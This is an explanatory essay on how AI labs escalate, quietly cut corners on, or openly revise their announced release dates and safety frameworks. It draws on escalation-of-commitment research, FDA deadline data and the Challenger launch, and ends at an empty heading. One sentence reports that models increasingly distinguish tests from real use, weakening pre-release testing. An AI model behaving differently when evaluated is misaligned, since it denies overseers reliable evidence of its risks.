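# Escalation of commitment and how AI labs revise announced timelines and voluntary safety frameworks

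## What are escalation, corner-cutting and honest revision?

Companies that build advanced AI publicly promise when a model will come out, how they will test it for danger, and what they will do if the tests go badly. Some of these promises fail because a training run takes longer than planned, a test turns up something unwelcome, a rival releases first, or the company comes to think that what it promised two years earlier was a mistake. The company then has to decide how to respond.

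A lab sometimes keeps its promise and accepts the drawbacks. Otherwise it may escalate, cut corners or revise the promise honestly. Escalation of commitment, a term from research on decision-making, means putting more into the original plan after evidence that it is failing, partly because of what the lab has already invested or promised. Quiet corner-cutting means leaving the promise's wording or date unchanged but doing less of the work behind it, without saying so. Honest revision means changing the promise openly and giving the reason, before or when the promise would have applied.

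These outcomes can overlap. Corner-cutting and honest revision describe what a company did and what it told people, whereas escalation also involves a claim about why the company acted that way. A company escalating its commitment to a date may well cut corners to meet it.

### What the labs promise

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A lab's safety framework is its published policy on how it will test for and limit catastrophic risks from those models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers pledged to publish a framework, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts. Twelve companies have published one so far.

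Most frameworks are built around if-then commitments, which are promises of the form "if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place". The level of ability that triggers the safeguards is called the capability threshold. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gives the example of a model that could coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. A lab with such a model may offer it only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get that coaching, and must keep the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A lab that cannot do both should not release or even store the model until it can.

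According to the primer, the promise appeals partly because people can accept it even if they disagree about the danger. Those who expect the dangerous ability soon get safeguards soon, and those who expect it late or never think they are committing to little beyond testing. This is a real advantage, but it also lets a lab make the promise while the need for safeguards seems remote, and find out only later how demanding they are.

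Labs have to use judgement to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. Nobody can run the decisive experiment, in which novices try to build and release a weapon with the model's help, so labs mostly use easier substitutes such as sets of biology questions. A model that seems harmless in such a test may prove more capable when prompted differently or given more tools. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers said they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. A less careful lab could conclude from similar results that its model was below the threshold, without changing its framework.

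The lab reports the results in the system card, a document it publishes with a model to describe the model's tests and risks (some labs call it a model card). This is often the best account outsiders have of the work behind a release.

### When persistence becomes escalation

*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) describes a situation in which someone puts money, time or effort into a course of action towards a goal, learns that it is not working, and must choose between investing further and withdrawing. Escalation means carrying on with the failing course. A lab that spends more on a project is not escalating if the project is going well or if the lab cannot withdraw. Experiments on when people escalate go back to the 1970s, and not all of them have held up when repeated.

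The usual argument against carrying on is that a rational person ignores sunk costs and looks only at future gains and costs. Sunk costs are money, time or effort that no later decision can recover. In *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue that past spending can properly affect a decision because it carries information, reputation is at stake, or money and time are limited. A lab that is four-fifths of the way through a training run has only a fifth left to pay for, and it has learned something about how the rest is likely to go. It may also have no budget left for an alternative.

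Consistency can also be reasonable in itself. In work summarised by the business school IESE, Shlomi Sher, Johannes Müller-Trede and Craig McKenzie point out that people often choose without a settled preference, and then have good reason to stick with their choice because doing so turns uncertainty into stability. A lab might have picked March over April almost at random, but March becomes the better choice once its customers have planned for it.

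A promise differs from money already spent because breaking it has future consequences, while the money is gone whatever the lab does next. A lab that keeps an awkward date to protect its credibility may be weighing those consequences correctly. In *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions*, Jackson, Howes and colleagues (2018) first define escalation as irrational, then concede that the act itself need not be. Whether it is irrational depends on the reasons for it, which may include overconfidence, embarrassment at admitting failure, or a need to justify the original choice.

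Drummond (2015), in *Knee deep in the big muddy*, a lecture on the subject, begins with BP and the entrepreneur Bunker Hunt, who drilled for oil in the Libyan desert for seven fruitless years before the order came to stop. Seven dry years alone do not show that drilling in the eighth would have been a mistake, since that depends on what the drillers had learned about the ground and what the next hole would cost. Similarly, a lab is justified in persisting if, knowing what it knows now, it expects the benefits of the next stage of work to outweigh the downsides, even if things later go badly. The downsides include further spending and any future harm from breaking a promise, but not money already spent.

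### What a lab can escalate

The simplest case of escalation involves a release date. A lab escalates if it gets bad news, such as a late model or a failed test, and commits more staff, computing power and money to meeting the original date instead of postponing the release.

Building ever larger models is a harder case, because it is unclear what would count as failure. Models have kept getting more capable, so the effort is succeeding if the goal is capability. To call it escalation, a critic would have to judge it against a different goal, such as building these models safely, and show that safeguards are falling behind. Two people can agree on every fact about a lab and still disagree about whether it is escalating, because they hold it to different goals.

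A lab can also escalate its commitment to a safety framework. Bengio and colleagues note that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. If a lab kept putting effort into tests its own staff no longer believed in, because its framework named them and a team had spent years building them, that would be escalation, even though the aim was safety. Dropping the tests and trying something else would be de-escalation, which means withdrawing from or redirecting a failing course of action.

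A lab that abandons a safety promise may be de-escalating one commitment while escalating another. Jackson and colleagues list publicly stated limits or stopping points among the pressures that push people to stop. A pause commitment, the promise to stop training or releasing models until the required safeguards exist, is such a limit. A lab that deletes it de-escalates on the framework, but also removes one of the few things that might have halted the larger programme. The deletion can therefore contribute to escalation in that programme, whether or not anyone intended it.

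### Questions to ask of a changed promise

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive framework versions to test whether labs disclosed their changes. A change counted as disclosed if someone who read only the lab's own account of the revision would learn that this particular commitment had changed, and in which direction. By that standard, the labs failed to disclose 64% of the material changes. By a looser standard, which required mentioning only the general class of commitment, the figure was 30%. The difference comes from cases where a lab named the topic but not how the commitment had changed. The exact percentages deserve some caution because an AI system did the first round of coding and Zhu, the only human coder, adjudicated about a third of the entries one by one.

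A 2025 California law requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Zhu objects that a justification explains why a framework changed and need not list what changed. A lab could therefore give a good reason for three edits without mentioning ten others.

The timing of a revision also matters. If a lab relaxes a safeguard a year before any of its models needs it, critics have a year to object. Making the same change in the week a model reaches the threshold looks much worse, though it can still be honest if the lab says plainly what it is doing. An explanation published only after the release admits the change but comes too late to count as honest revision. California's 30-day deadline does not guarantee that the explanation comes first, because a lab can release a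 model within those 30 days.

Another question is whether the change makes the promise easier or harder to keep. Zhu counts a change as material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strong the obligation is (from "must" down to "may"), what the lab will disclose, or what follows from a result. Three-quarters of the changes in the sample weakened or removed a commitment. Making a promise easier to keep is not always bad, since a lab may be dropping a useless test. Some promises are so loose that the question hardly applies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from older high-risk industries and found a median score of 18%. They criticize phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" around decisions as serious as pausing development.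 Such wording makes it very hard to show that a lab has broken its promise.

The final question is whether the underlying work shrank. This question matters most for safety and is the hardest for outsiders to answer. They can compare the system card with the previous model's and look at which tests the lab ran, how long it ran them, and who else took part.

### An invented case

Suppose a lab announces that it will release a model on 31 March after six weeks of safety testing, which should begin on 17 February. The model is not ready, and testing begins four weeks late, on 17 March. That leaves two weeks for testing before the announced release date, and the full six weeks would end on 28 April.

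| Outcome | Inside the lab | What outsiders can find |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation on the date | Testers warn that the work will not fit and that early results are poor. Managers add people and money and hold the date, because they have announced it and paid for the launch. | Release on 31 March; a system card with the usual tests; perhaps hurried fixes afterwards, or former staff describing the rush |
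| Justified persistence | Testers say that extra people and computing power can get the whole programme done in two weeks, and they turn out to be right. | Release on 31 March; a system card with the usual tests |
| Quiet corner-cutting | The lab runs two weeks of tests and drops the rest. | Release on 31 March; a card that mentions "pre-release testing" without dates; fewer tests than last time; outside testers who say they had only days |
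| Honest revision of the date | The lab runs all six weeks of tests. | A post on 18 March explaining the late start; release on 28 April |
| Honest revision of the testing promise | The lab runs two weeks of tests and drops the rest. | A post on 18 March saying that testing will last two weeks, and why; release on 31 March; a card listing what the lab left out |

The lab that cuts corners and the lab that openly shortens its testing do the same amount of testing. If two weeks are too few to catch a dangerous flaw, disclosing the change does not make the model safer, but it gives customers, regulators and rivals nearly two weeks to object or take their own precautions. The lab that postpones its release breaks its promise about the date but keeps the one about testing, so whether it "kept its word" depends on which promise is meant.

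### From traces to motives

In this example, the public record looks nearly the same whether the managers escalated or had good reason to persist. Telling the two apart requires knowing what the testers advised and how the managers interpreted that advice, and labs seldom publish either. Even hurried fixes after the launch are weak evidence of escalation, because a reasonable decision to launch can also turn out badly.

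Another reason frameworks are weak evidence of motive is that documented commitments may not match actual practice, as Stelling and colleagues warn. A lab can weaken its text, perhaps because lawyers wanted fewer binding sentences, while its staff work as before. It can also leave the text unchanged while doing less of the work it describes. Outside checks could detect these gaps between text and practice, but Bengio and colleagues describe such checks as limited so far, with no standardised external audits.

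Weakening a commitment without saying so looks more damning, but Zhu considers an innocent explanation as well as a guilty one. The innocent explanation is structural secrecy, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan used to explain the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. No one in a specialised organisation sees the whole, so the people who write the list of changes miss those they don't know about. The guilty explanation is decoupling, in which an organisation displays one set of rules and works by another. If structural secrecy were the cause, labs should omit weakened and strengthened commitments at similar rates, whereas if decoupling were the cause, they should omit mostly the weakened ones. In Zhu's sample, the labs failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. The difference favours decoupling, but it is hardly enough to show that any particular lab is doing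 it, since the labs also failed to identify more than half of the changes that would have made them look good.

A lab's stated reason for a decision shows what it was willing to say in public, and that reason may be true, partly true or an afterthought. Internal messages from before the decision, or sworn testimony about what the managers knew when they made it, would be better evidence of the actual reason.

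## When do people and organisations escalate?

Outsiders seldom learn why managers stuck with a plan. Experimenters therefore give many people the same failing project and vary one detail, such as who chose it or how much money has already been spent. If varying that detail makes people invest more, the detail is at least one cause of persistence. Most research on escalation takes this form, and most participants are students or online volunteers spending imaginary money.

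### Responsibility for the first choice

Barry Staw, an organisational psychologist, introduced the idea of escalation in 1976 with an experiment on 240 business students. Each played a finance executive at a company whose earnings were falling. Half chose either the consumer products or the industrial products division to receive an extra $10 million for development. The other half read that someone else had chosen. Everyone then looked at five years of results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or kept losing money, and split a further $20 million between the two divisions.

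Students who had picked the division themselves and then seen it fail gave it about $13 million on average, while the other three groups gave the chosen division between $8 million and $9.5 million. Neither bad results nor responsibility made much difference alone.

Staw explained escalation as self-justification. In the version of this argument in *Vicarious Entrapment*, a later paper, people want to think well of themselves, and a failure they caused threatens that view. Investing more keeps open the chance that their first choice will prove right.

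The finding has replicated poorly. Michał Białek, Michał Węgrzyn and Ethan Meyers (*Economics and Business Review*, 2021) gave Staw's scenario in Polish to 365 people after exclusions, a sample about 50% larger than the original. Participants put more money into whichever division had done well, and whether they had made the first choice themselves had no detectable effect. Nor did the combination of responsibility and failure, on which Staw's theory depends (p = 0.70). The sample gave an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation between two halves of the participants, so a gap like Staw's should have been easy to detect.

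Białek and colleagues changed one part of the original procedure. Staw's students wrote a short justification of their first choice after making it. Białek and colleagues left this step out because Staw's hypothesis did not mention it and because writing might improve people's memory of the facts. That makes theirs a cleaner test of responsibility. But writing down reasons could plausibly bind people to a decision, and it is the part of Staw's procedure that most resembles a company publishing a plan. The two experiments cannot show whether leaving it out is why Białek and colleagues did not find Staw's effect.

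Other attempts had mixed results. In a preregistered analysis, Dhanda and colleagues found partial support for Staw. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, redesigned the experiment using the standard methods of experimental economics. Their participants did react differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and when they had made the original investment themselves. Białek and colleagues list earlier tests that found the effect in simulated management decisions but not in marketing ones, and among German participants but not Chinese ones.

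A related idea is that people who have made a bad choice seek information that makes it look good. A widely cited 1987 study by Conlon and Parks reported this bias, but Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) did not find it in three experiments, one of them a direct replication.

In some settings, being responsible for a failing decision probably makes some people invest more in it, but nobody has identified which people or which settings. The argument that a lab's leaders must be escalating because they chose the plan relies on this effect, which several careful tests did not find.

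### Money already spent

In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) focused more on the effect of money already spent than on responsibility. Their best-known question asked students to imagine being president of an airline company that had spent $10 million on building a plane invisible to radar. With the project 90% complete, a rival started selling a faster and much more economical radar-invisible plane. The students had to decide whether to spend the last 10% of the research money. Other students answered versions in which the company had not yet spent anything, or in which they judged, as outsiders, what a company called Acme should do.

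| Version of the question | Students who would spend the money |
|---|---|
| You are president, project 90% complete | 41 of 48 (85%) |
| You are president, nothing spent, plane would cost $1 million | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| You are president, nothing spent, plane would cost $10 million | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Acme, project 90% complete | 37 of 58 (64%) |
| Acme, nothing spent, plane would cost $1 million | 2 of 37 (5%) |

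Personal responsibility adds about 20 percentage points when the project is nearly complete. The rest of the gap appears even when the student has no stake in the project, which counts against the view that escalation is mainly about protecting one's self-image. Students told that the plane was nearly complete also gave it a better chance of financial success, 41 out of 100 on average, against 34 among those starting from nothing. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether this optimism led students to invest or followed from their decision to invest.

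Researchers tested the sunk-cost effect with real money at the Ohio University Theater. The first 60 people to buy season tickets were randomly charged the normal $15, $2 less or $7 less. Over the first half of the season, those who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. Everyone could see the same plays, so the groups should have differed only in how much they had already spent.

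The design is elegant, but the evidence is thin. Removing couples who had bought tickets together left only 54 people. The overall analysis found no significant effect of price, and the result rests on two comparisons planned in advance, each with a one-tailed test. A $2 discount apparently had as much effect as a $7 one. In the second half of the season, the three groups did not differ significantly.

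The paper's own figures cast doubt on another of their questions. A student has bought a $100 ski trip to Michigan and then a $50 trip to Wisconsin, expects to enjoy Wisconsin more, and discovers that both are on the same weekend. Of 61 students, 33 chose Michigan, apparently because it had cost more. In a later version the student had won a free trip to either place, with the same prices attached, and 44 of 86 still chose Michigan even though they had no spending to justify. Many students may have read a high price as a sign of a better trip, despite what the question told them to assume.

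Arkes and Blumer put the original ski question to another 181 students to see whether studying economics helped people ignore sunk costs. Only about a third chose Michigan, the more expensive trip, and studying economics made no difference. Michigan was the choice of 20 of 61 students in an economics class that had covered sunk costs, and of 22 of 61 psychology students who had never taken economics.

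Later work has not resolved this. Białek and colleagues cite one successful replication of the sunk cost effect, from 2021, and several failures. They also cite studies with mixed results. In one, by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, the same people showed a sunk cost effect in hypothetical scenarios and the reverse when they made actual choices in an experiment. What people say they would do with an imaginary $10 million may therefore not predict what they do with a real budget.

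### Almost finished

The radar-blank plane example has a further difficulty, because the company that has spent 90% of the money is also 90% of the way to a plane. Its president can get a $10 million plane for another $1 million, while the comparison groups were offered a $1 million plane for $1 million or a $10 million plane for $10 million. A student who ignored past spending might still prefer the president's deal to either of the others.

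In *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource-Allocation Decisions*, Conlon and Garland (1993) tried to separate the effect of money already spent (sunk cost) from the effect of how complete a project was. They varied both in two experiments, which allowed comparisons that the original scenario did not, such as an expensive project that had barely begun against a cheap one that was nearly done. They concluded that completion may dominate any effect of sunk cost. Much of what earlier researchers had attributed to sunk cost could therefore reflect how little work remained.

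Being close to finishing a project can be a good reason to continue. It becomes a bias when people want to finish for the sake of finishing, even if the completed project will be worth less than the remaining cost. The radar-blank plane may be an example, since a rival has a better product, but the scenario does not include the price the inferior plane would sell for, which is needed to decide.

*The Consequences of Completion*, which combines one study of groups with two of individuals, linked being close to finishing a project both to further investment and to a willingness to conceal negative information about it. If this holds in companies, the people closest to a launch would be less forthcoming about problems when their superiors most need to hear about them. In an AI lab, safety testing tends to happen late in a model's development, after most of the work and money has gone in. A manager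 near the end of a project has reasons to continue that are unrelated to pride or past spending, and some of those reasons are sound.

### Why people carry on

If people escalate to justify their own decisions, escalation should be strongest among those who made the original choice. The Acme version of the plane question suggests that much of the escalation remains even when people aren't responsible for that choice, so self-justification can't be the only cause.

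One possible explanation comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses. In this theory, people judge outcomes against a starting point, and each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before. The economist Richard Thaler applied the theory to sunk costs. Arkes and Blumer give an example adapted from Thaler, in which two friends have tickets for a football game. One won a ticket in a radio contest and the other paid $12. A blizzard begins, and only the friend who paid still wants to go.

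Suppose that sitting through the blizzard is as bad as losing $12, and that a loss of x dollars feels like −√x. Losing $12 then feels like −3.46, and losing $24 feels like −4.90. Let the game itself be worth 3.46, so that the friend with the free ticket is indifferent: going gives 3.46 − 3.46 = 0, the same as staying in. For the friend who paid, staying in means a bare loss of $12, which feels like −3.46. Going means the ticket and the blizzard together, offset by the game, which comes to 3.46 − 4.90 = −1.44. The friend who paid therefore goes. In general, if g is the game, c the cost of the blizzard and p the ticket price, and if v(g) = −v(−c), then

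v(g) + v(−(c + p)) > v(−p).

The blizzard hurts less when it comes on top of a loss the person already feels, but only if they still count the $12 as a loss when deciding. Someone who has got used to the loss is in the same position as the friend with the free ticket. That would fit the theatre experiment, in which any effect of price had disappeared after six months, although there were so few theatregoers that this could also be due to chance.

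Arkes and Blumer thought that prospect theory described the pattern but didn't explain why people find it so hard to write money off. Their explanation was that people hate to look wasteful. In another of their questions, a person has bought two identical frozen dinners, one for $3 and one for $5, cooks both, and can eat only one. The choice makes no difference to the person's finances, and most students said so, but 21 chose to eat the $5 dinner and only 2 chose the $3 one.

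Aversion to waste has replicated somewhat better than responsibility. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* repeated, with 659 participants, three studies from a 1996 paper by Arkes. Two effects replicated, at about 60% and 40% of their original sizes. The third, in a scenario about a tax program, was close to zero.

Other explanations do not treat persistence as a mistake. Someone who has waited a long time for a bus may be right to keep waiting, because the bus becomes more likely to arrive the longer they wait. Arkes and Blumer credit Northcraft and Wolf with this objection and accept that it applies to many experiments in which people wait for a reward. It also applies to much engineering, because progress on hard technical problems is uneven and a team that gave up at the first bad result would finish very little.

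Persistence can also be sensible for the manager and bad for the company. Harrison and Harrell (1993), in *Impact of Adverse Selection on Managers' Project Evaluation Decisions*, tested this in an experiment where the decision-maker knew things the company's owners did not and had an incentive to shirk. They argue that under those conditions, continuing a failing project may be rational for the manager although it looks irrational to the owners. A manager whose bonus depends on a launch can want it to go ahead without any psychological bias. This is very hard to tell apart from self-justification from the outside, but the remedies differ. Changing the bonus might fix the incentive problem but would probably not reduce self-justification.

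### Does a public promise make it harder to back down?

People can commit to something without spending any money on it. Arkes and Blumer give the example of "low-balling", a sales technique in which a dealer gets a customer to agree to buy a car at a discount and then withdraws the discount. Having agreed, the customer is more willing to pay the higher price. Arkes and Blumer treat this as separate from the sunk cost effect because the customer has made only a verbal commitment and has not yet lost any money. If they are right, a company could feel bound by an announced date before it had spent anything on meeting it.

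The classic experiment on social pressure is Fox and Staw's *The Trapped Administrator* (1979). Participants played administrators who had chosen a policy, and the experimenters varied how secure their jobs were and how much resistance the policy had met. Those with insecure jobs and a contested policy were the most committed to it. The result suggests that opposition can strengthen commitment to a decision, at least when the decision-maker has something to lose, but it provides little evidence about the effect of having made a promise.

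More recent work has examined how observers judge people who persist. In the first of three experiments in *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021), 429 Americans read about a chief executive whose company had almost completed a product when a competitor launched a better one. Some read that the executive finished the product anyway, and others that the executive stopped the project to limit the company's losses. Readers rated the executive who finished the product about 0.4 standard deviations higher on both integrity and benevolence. The difference in perceived ability was less than half as large.

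In the second experiment, 602 people could send money to someone who had supposedly faced the same choice. The experimenters tripled whatever they sent, and the recipient decided how much to give back. People sent 60% of their money to those who had carried on with the product and 47% to those who had dropped it. Those who had carried on were sent 29% more, even though most people would reject that decision if no money had yet been spent.

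Dorison and colleagues also tested whether people respond to this by escalating more when others are watching, and found no such effect among 1,589 participants. The odds of carrying on were 1.05 times as high when a partner would see the choice (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.32). They suggest that people may have absorbed the audience's standards so thoroughly that it no longer matters whether anyone is looking. That is possible, but the simpler reading is that being watched has little effect in this setting. The result also needs some caution because 42% of the first batch of recruits failed the comprehension checks and were excluded from the analysis.

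*Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* provides contrary evidence. In a task that required effort, participants persisted more when they believed their partner could see their decisions. The researchers had not predicted this, so it needs to be tested again before it can count as strong evidence. None of these experiments with an audience asked people to announce a plan and then gave them reason to abandon it. The evidence that public promises cause escalation is therefore weaker than the idea's popularity suggests.

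The findings on trust seem relevant to AI labs. When a lab cannot keep both its launch date and its testing promise, its wish to look consistent will push it towards keeping the date if it needs the trust of its customers more than that of the people who care about its safety framework, and towards keeping the testing promise otherwise.

### A nuclear plant and some bad loans

Studies of real organisations can cover larger stakes and longer histories than experiments can, but they cannot control other variables. Ross and Staw (1993), in *Organizational Escalation and Exit*, studied the Shoreham nuclear power plant on Long Island, partly because almost all earlier research had concerned individuals. The Long Island Lighting Company estimated the cost at $75 million when it announced the plant in 1966. By 1989, when the company gave up Shoreham in a deal with New York State, the cost had passed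 $5 billion and the plant had never gone into commercial operation.

Shoreham shows how far an organisation can escalate, but it is poor evidence about why. At many points the company could have judged, perhaps correctly, that finishing the power station would cost less than the station would be worth. Researchers also picked the case because it was a notorious failure. To know whether the company's reasoning was unusually bad, we would want to compare it with utilities that reasoned the same way, overran by as much, and ended up with a plant that ran for forty years.

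People can also incur sunk costs deliberately to make a project harder to stop. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to get new plants under construction before protesters noticed, on the theory that nobody would stop a project with "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground". An executive who plans this way is exploiting the sunk cost effect in other people rather than succumbing to it.

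Bank lending offers something closer to a test, since banks make many similar loans and must eventually recognise losses on the bad ones. In *Escalation at the credit window*, Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) reasoned that managers who had approved a loan would be slow to write it off, but their successors would not. They followed 132 Californian banks over nine years. Banks whose senior managers had left went on to set aside more money for losses and write off more bad loans. This is among the best field evidence for the responsibility effect, and it comes from people with real money and careers at stake.

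Incentives are an obvious rival explanation, though. A new manager gains by declaring every loss at once, because everyone will still blame the previous manager and next year's results will look better by comparison. The previous manager's reluctance to declare the losses may have been just as calculated, so neither manager need have misjudged the loans.

Personal ties may also make escalation more likely. *Relationship banking and escalating commitments to bad loans* used data on small Texas banks from 1994 to 2002 and found that those in smaller counties, where bankers presumably know their borrowers better, escalated more on bad loans. The same closeness may help a sound business keep its credit through a bad year. A bank that never kept lending to struggling customers would escalate less but might lose some good ones.

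*Banking on Commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002), the bank study most relevant to safety frameworks, examined a bank that tried to prevent escalation by sorting borrowers by risk. Loan officers were supposed to move a borrower whose position worsened into a riskier category, which brought closer monitoring and could bring a change of decision-maker. These measures restrained escalation when they applied, but officers became reluctant to put deteriorating borrowers in the category that would trigger them. An honest assessment now had unwelcome consequences for the officer making it, and some of the problem moved from the lending decision to the assessment. Attempts to curb escalation through accountability have also had problems in the laboratory. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists only one attempt to repeat a well-known comparison of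 such techniques, and it failed.

An if-then commitment has the same structure as the bank's rule, since a lab that judges a model to have reached a capability threshold must then adopt expensive safeguards. The loan officers' behaviour gives some reason to expect that lab staff will, without conscious dishonesty, find the evidence a little less alarming than they otherwise would. Stricter safeguards above the threshold cannot fix this on their own, because they make it even more expensive to conclude that a model has reached it.

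### From single managers to AI companies

Each student in Staw's experiment decided alone, in one sitting, from a few pages of material, whereas a lab decides over months, through meetings in which some people will have opposed the plan from the start. Experiments with single participants cannot show whether groups correct the errors of individuals or add to them. As Dorison and colleagues note, Sleesman and colleagues complained in the field's main meta-analysis (2012) that researchers had concentrated on features of the project and individual psychology and neglected social and structural factors. The neglected factors may well be the important ones for a company with directors and shareholders. The meta-analysis also predates the failed Polish replication and the partial one by Dhanda and colleagues, so an average taken from it could overstate the responsibility effect.

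In an organisation, unlike in experiments on individuals, a board can replace the people who made a decision, and the Californian banks suggest that this helps reduce escalation. But *Vicarious Entrapment* describes how a successor who feels a bond with the original decision-maker can also feel the urge to justify the decision. Companies often promote insiders, who may feel such a bond. By the same reasoning, staff who did not write a safety framework should find it easier to abandon, whether it has stopped working or merely become inconvenient.

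Competition makes it harder to say what counts as bad news. In the radar-blank plane story, finishing is pointless because a rival has a better product. When one AI lab releases a strong model, a competitor a few months behind may still have good reason to continue, since a second-best model can find customers and building it may help with the next one. The other lab's success could equally be a reason to hurry. Participants in the experiments learn fairly plainly that their project is failing, but managers at a lab rarely get so clear a signal.

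Investors may also reward a chief executive for appearing resolute or punish one for a delay, and a manager who responds to that is reading the incentives correctly. In nearly all of these experiments, the company that makes a bad decision bears the losses, but if a lab skips tests to hold a launch date, much of the possible harm falls on people outside the lab. Its managers could ignore money already spent, weigh the lab's own gains and losses correctly, and still press ahead when they ought to stop.

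## What do deadlines do to safety checks in other fields?

Drug regulators, space engineers and programmers have had to check work by fixed deadlines for much longer than AI labs have. In a few cases, the records are good enough to compare what happened near a deadline with what happened at other times.

### Drugs approved just before the deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs. A 1992 law let it charge companies for reviews, and in exchange the agency agreed to deadlines. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the FDA promised to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months of the application, or six months for priority drugs. No law required it to keep this promise. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

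*Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared what happened after drugs went on sale, depending on whether the FDA had approved them in the last two months before a deadline or at any other time.

| Later event | Odds ratio, approved just before the deadline against other times | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
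| New "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer drops at least one dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The odds of a safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline. Companies rarely withdraw drugs, so this estimate is very imprecise, and the true odds could be anywhere from 1.3 to nearly 28 times as high.

Carpenter and colleagues also found that once the FDA had deadlines for its drug reviews, approvals bunched in the weeks before them. This suggests that the deadlines changed some decisions. A reviewer who still has doubts as the date approaches can approve the drug, turn it down or miss the deadline, and some of those who approved might otherwise have asked for another analysis.

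A less worrying explanation is that reviewers can clear simple applications early, which leaves the difficult ones until the end, and difficult drugs would cause more problems later however long the review took. The comparison group partly answers this objection, because it included drugs approved after their deadlines, many of which were presumably difficult too.

FDA staff disputed the finding in a letter to the journal, saying that the data contained errors and that their own reanalysis did not support the result. Carpenter and colleagues rechecked the data and stood by their conclusion. There were so few withdrawals that moving a handful of drugs from one group to the other can change the result, so the study is suggestive at best. Even if it is right, the deadlines may have been worth having, since patients also benefit from getting a good drug a year earlier.

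### Two explanations of the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets had failed in the cold.

The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, spent a chapter of its 1986 report on the launch schedule. NASA had once hoped to fly a mission a week, and in 1985 it still projected 24 a year by 1990. It flew nine in 1985, with difficulty, and planned 15 for 1986, more than the Commission thought it could fly. Some contractor employees were working 72 hours a week or more. Spare parts were so scarce that, of the roughly 300 parts Challenger needed, technicians took 45 from other shuttles.

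The flights were also too close together for NASA to learn from each one before the next. NASA held Challenger's main readiness review while the previous mission was still in orbit. Four days after the review, inspectors found O-ring erosion in the previous mission's boosters, too late to be considered in the formal launch preparations. The shuttle's brakes had also been badly damaged on that mission, and the manager responsible for them learned the extent of the damage two days after Challenger was lost.

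The Commission found no sign that anyone outside NASA had pressed for the launch, and everyone with a key role in the decision denied it under oath. The pressure it described came from NASA's own promises to customers, who expected a certain number of flights a year to launch on time.

The Centaur booster is a better example of a project with a deadline that nobody could move. It was due to send two spacecraft towards Jupiter in May 1986, and missing the launch window meant waiting a year for the planets to line up again. NASA granted several safety waivers and, in its hurry, left out improvements that it planned for a later military version. After the Challenger accident, it set aside more than $75 million to add them. The Commission said nobody could know whether the safety panel would have let the original version fly.

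The Commission put much of the blame for the launch decision on missing information. The officials who decided to launch did not know the recent history of the O-rings. They also did not know that Thiokol, which made the boosters, had first advised in writing against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, or that its engineers still objected after their managers had changed position. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

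The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers had not knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. Engineers had first seen O-ring erosion in 1981, although the design allowed for none. They analysed it, concluded that there was enough safety margin, and accepted it. Later flights came back with more erosion but no disaster, and each safe return made the next case easier to accept. By 1986 engineers expected to find erosion. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance.

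According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, Vaughan traces both the Challenger disaster and the 2003 Columbia disaster to a history of decisions by politicians, managers and engineers, and warns that economic strain and schedule pressure persist at NASA. In this account, the pressure acts over years by shaping what people come to regard as normal.

The two accounts differ on what another week would have achieved. If the Commission was right, officials with more time would have heard about the latest erosion and the engineers' objections, and would probably have called off the launch. Vaughan's account implies that they might well have looked at the latest erosion and judged it acceptable, as in all the earlier cases.

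Schedule pressure and normalised deviance therefore have different signs. Schedule pressure should show in the weeks before a launch, as double shifts, last-minute waivers, shortened training and test results that arrive after the meeting where they were needed. Normalised deviance can occur without any rush. Every review may be complete and follow the rules, and the problem is visible only across a series of launches, as the same anomaly keeps returning and reviewers relax the limit to allow it. In an AI lab, the equivalents would be a test programme cut from six weeks to two, and a capability threshold that the lab raises each time a model comes near it. Postponing the launch would help with schedule pressure but probably not with normalised deviance.

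### Late software and the people who hide it

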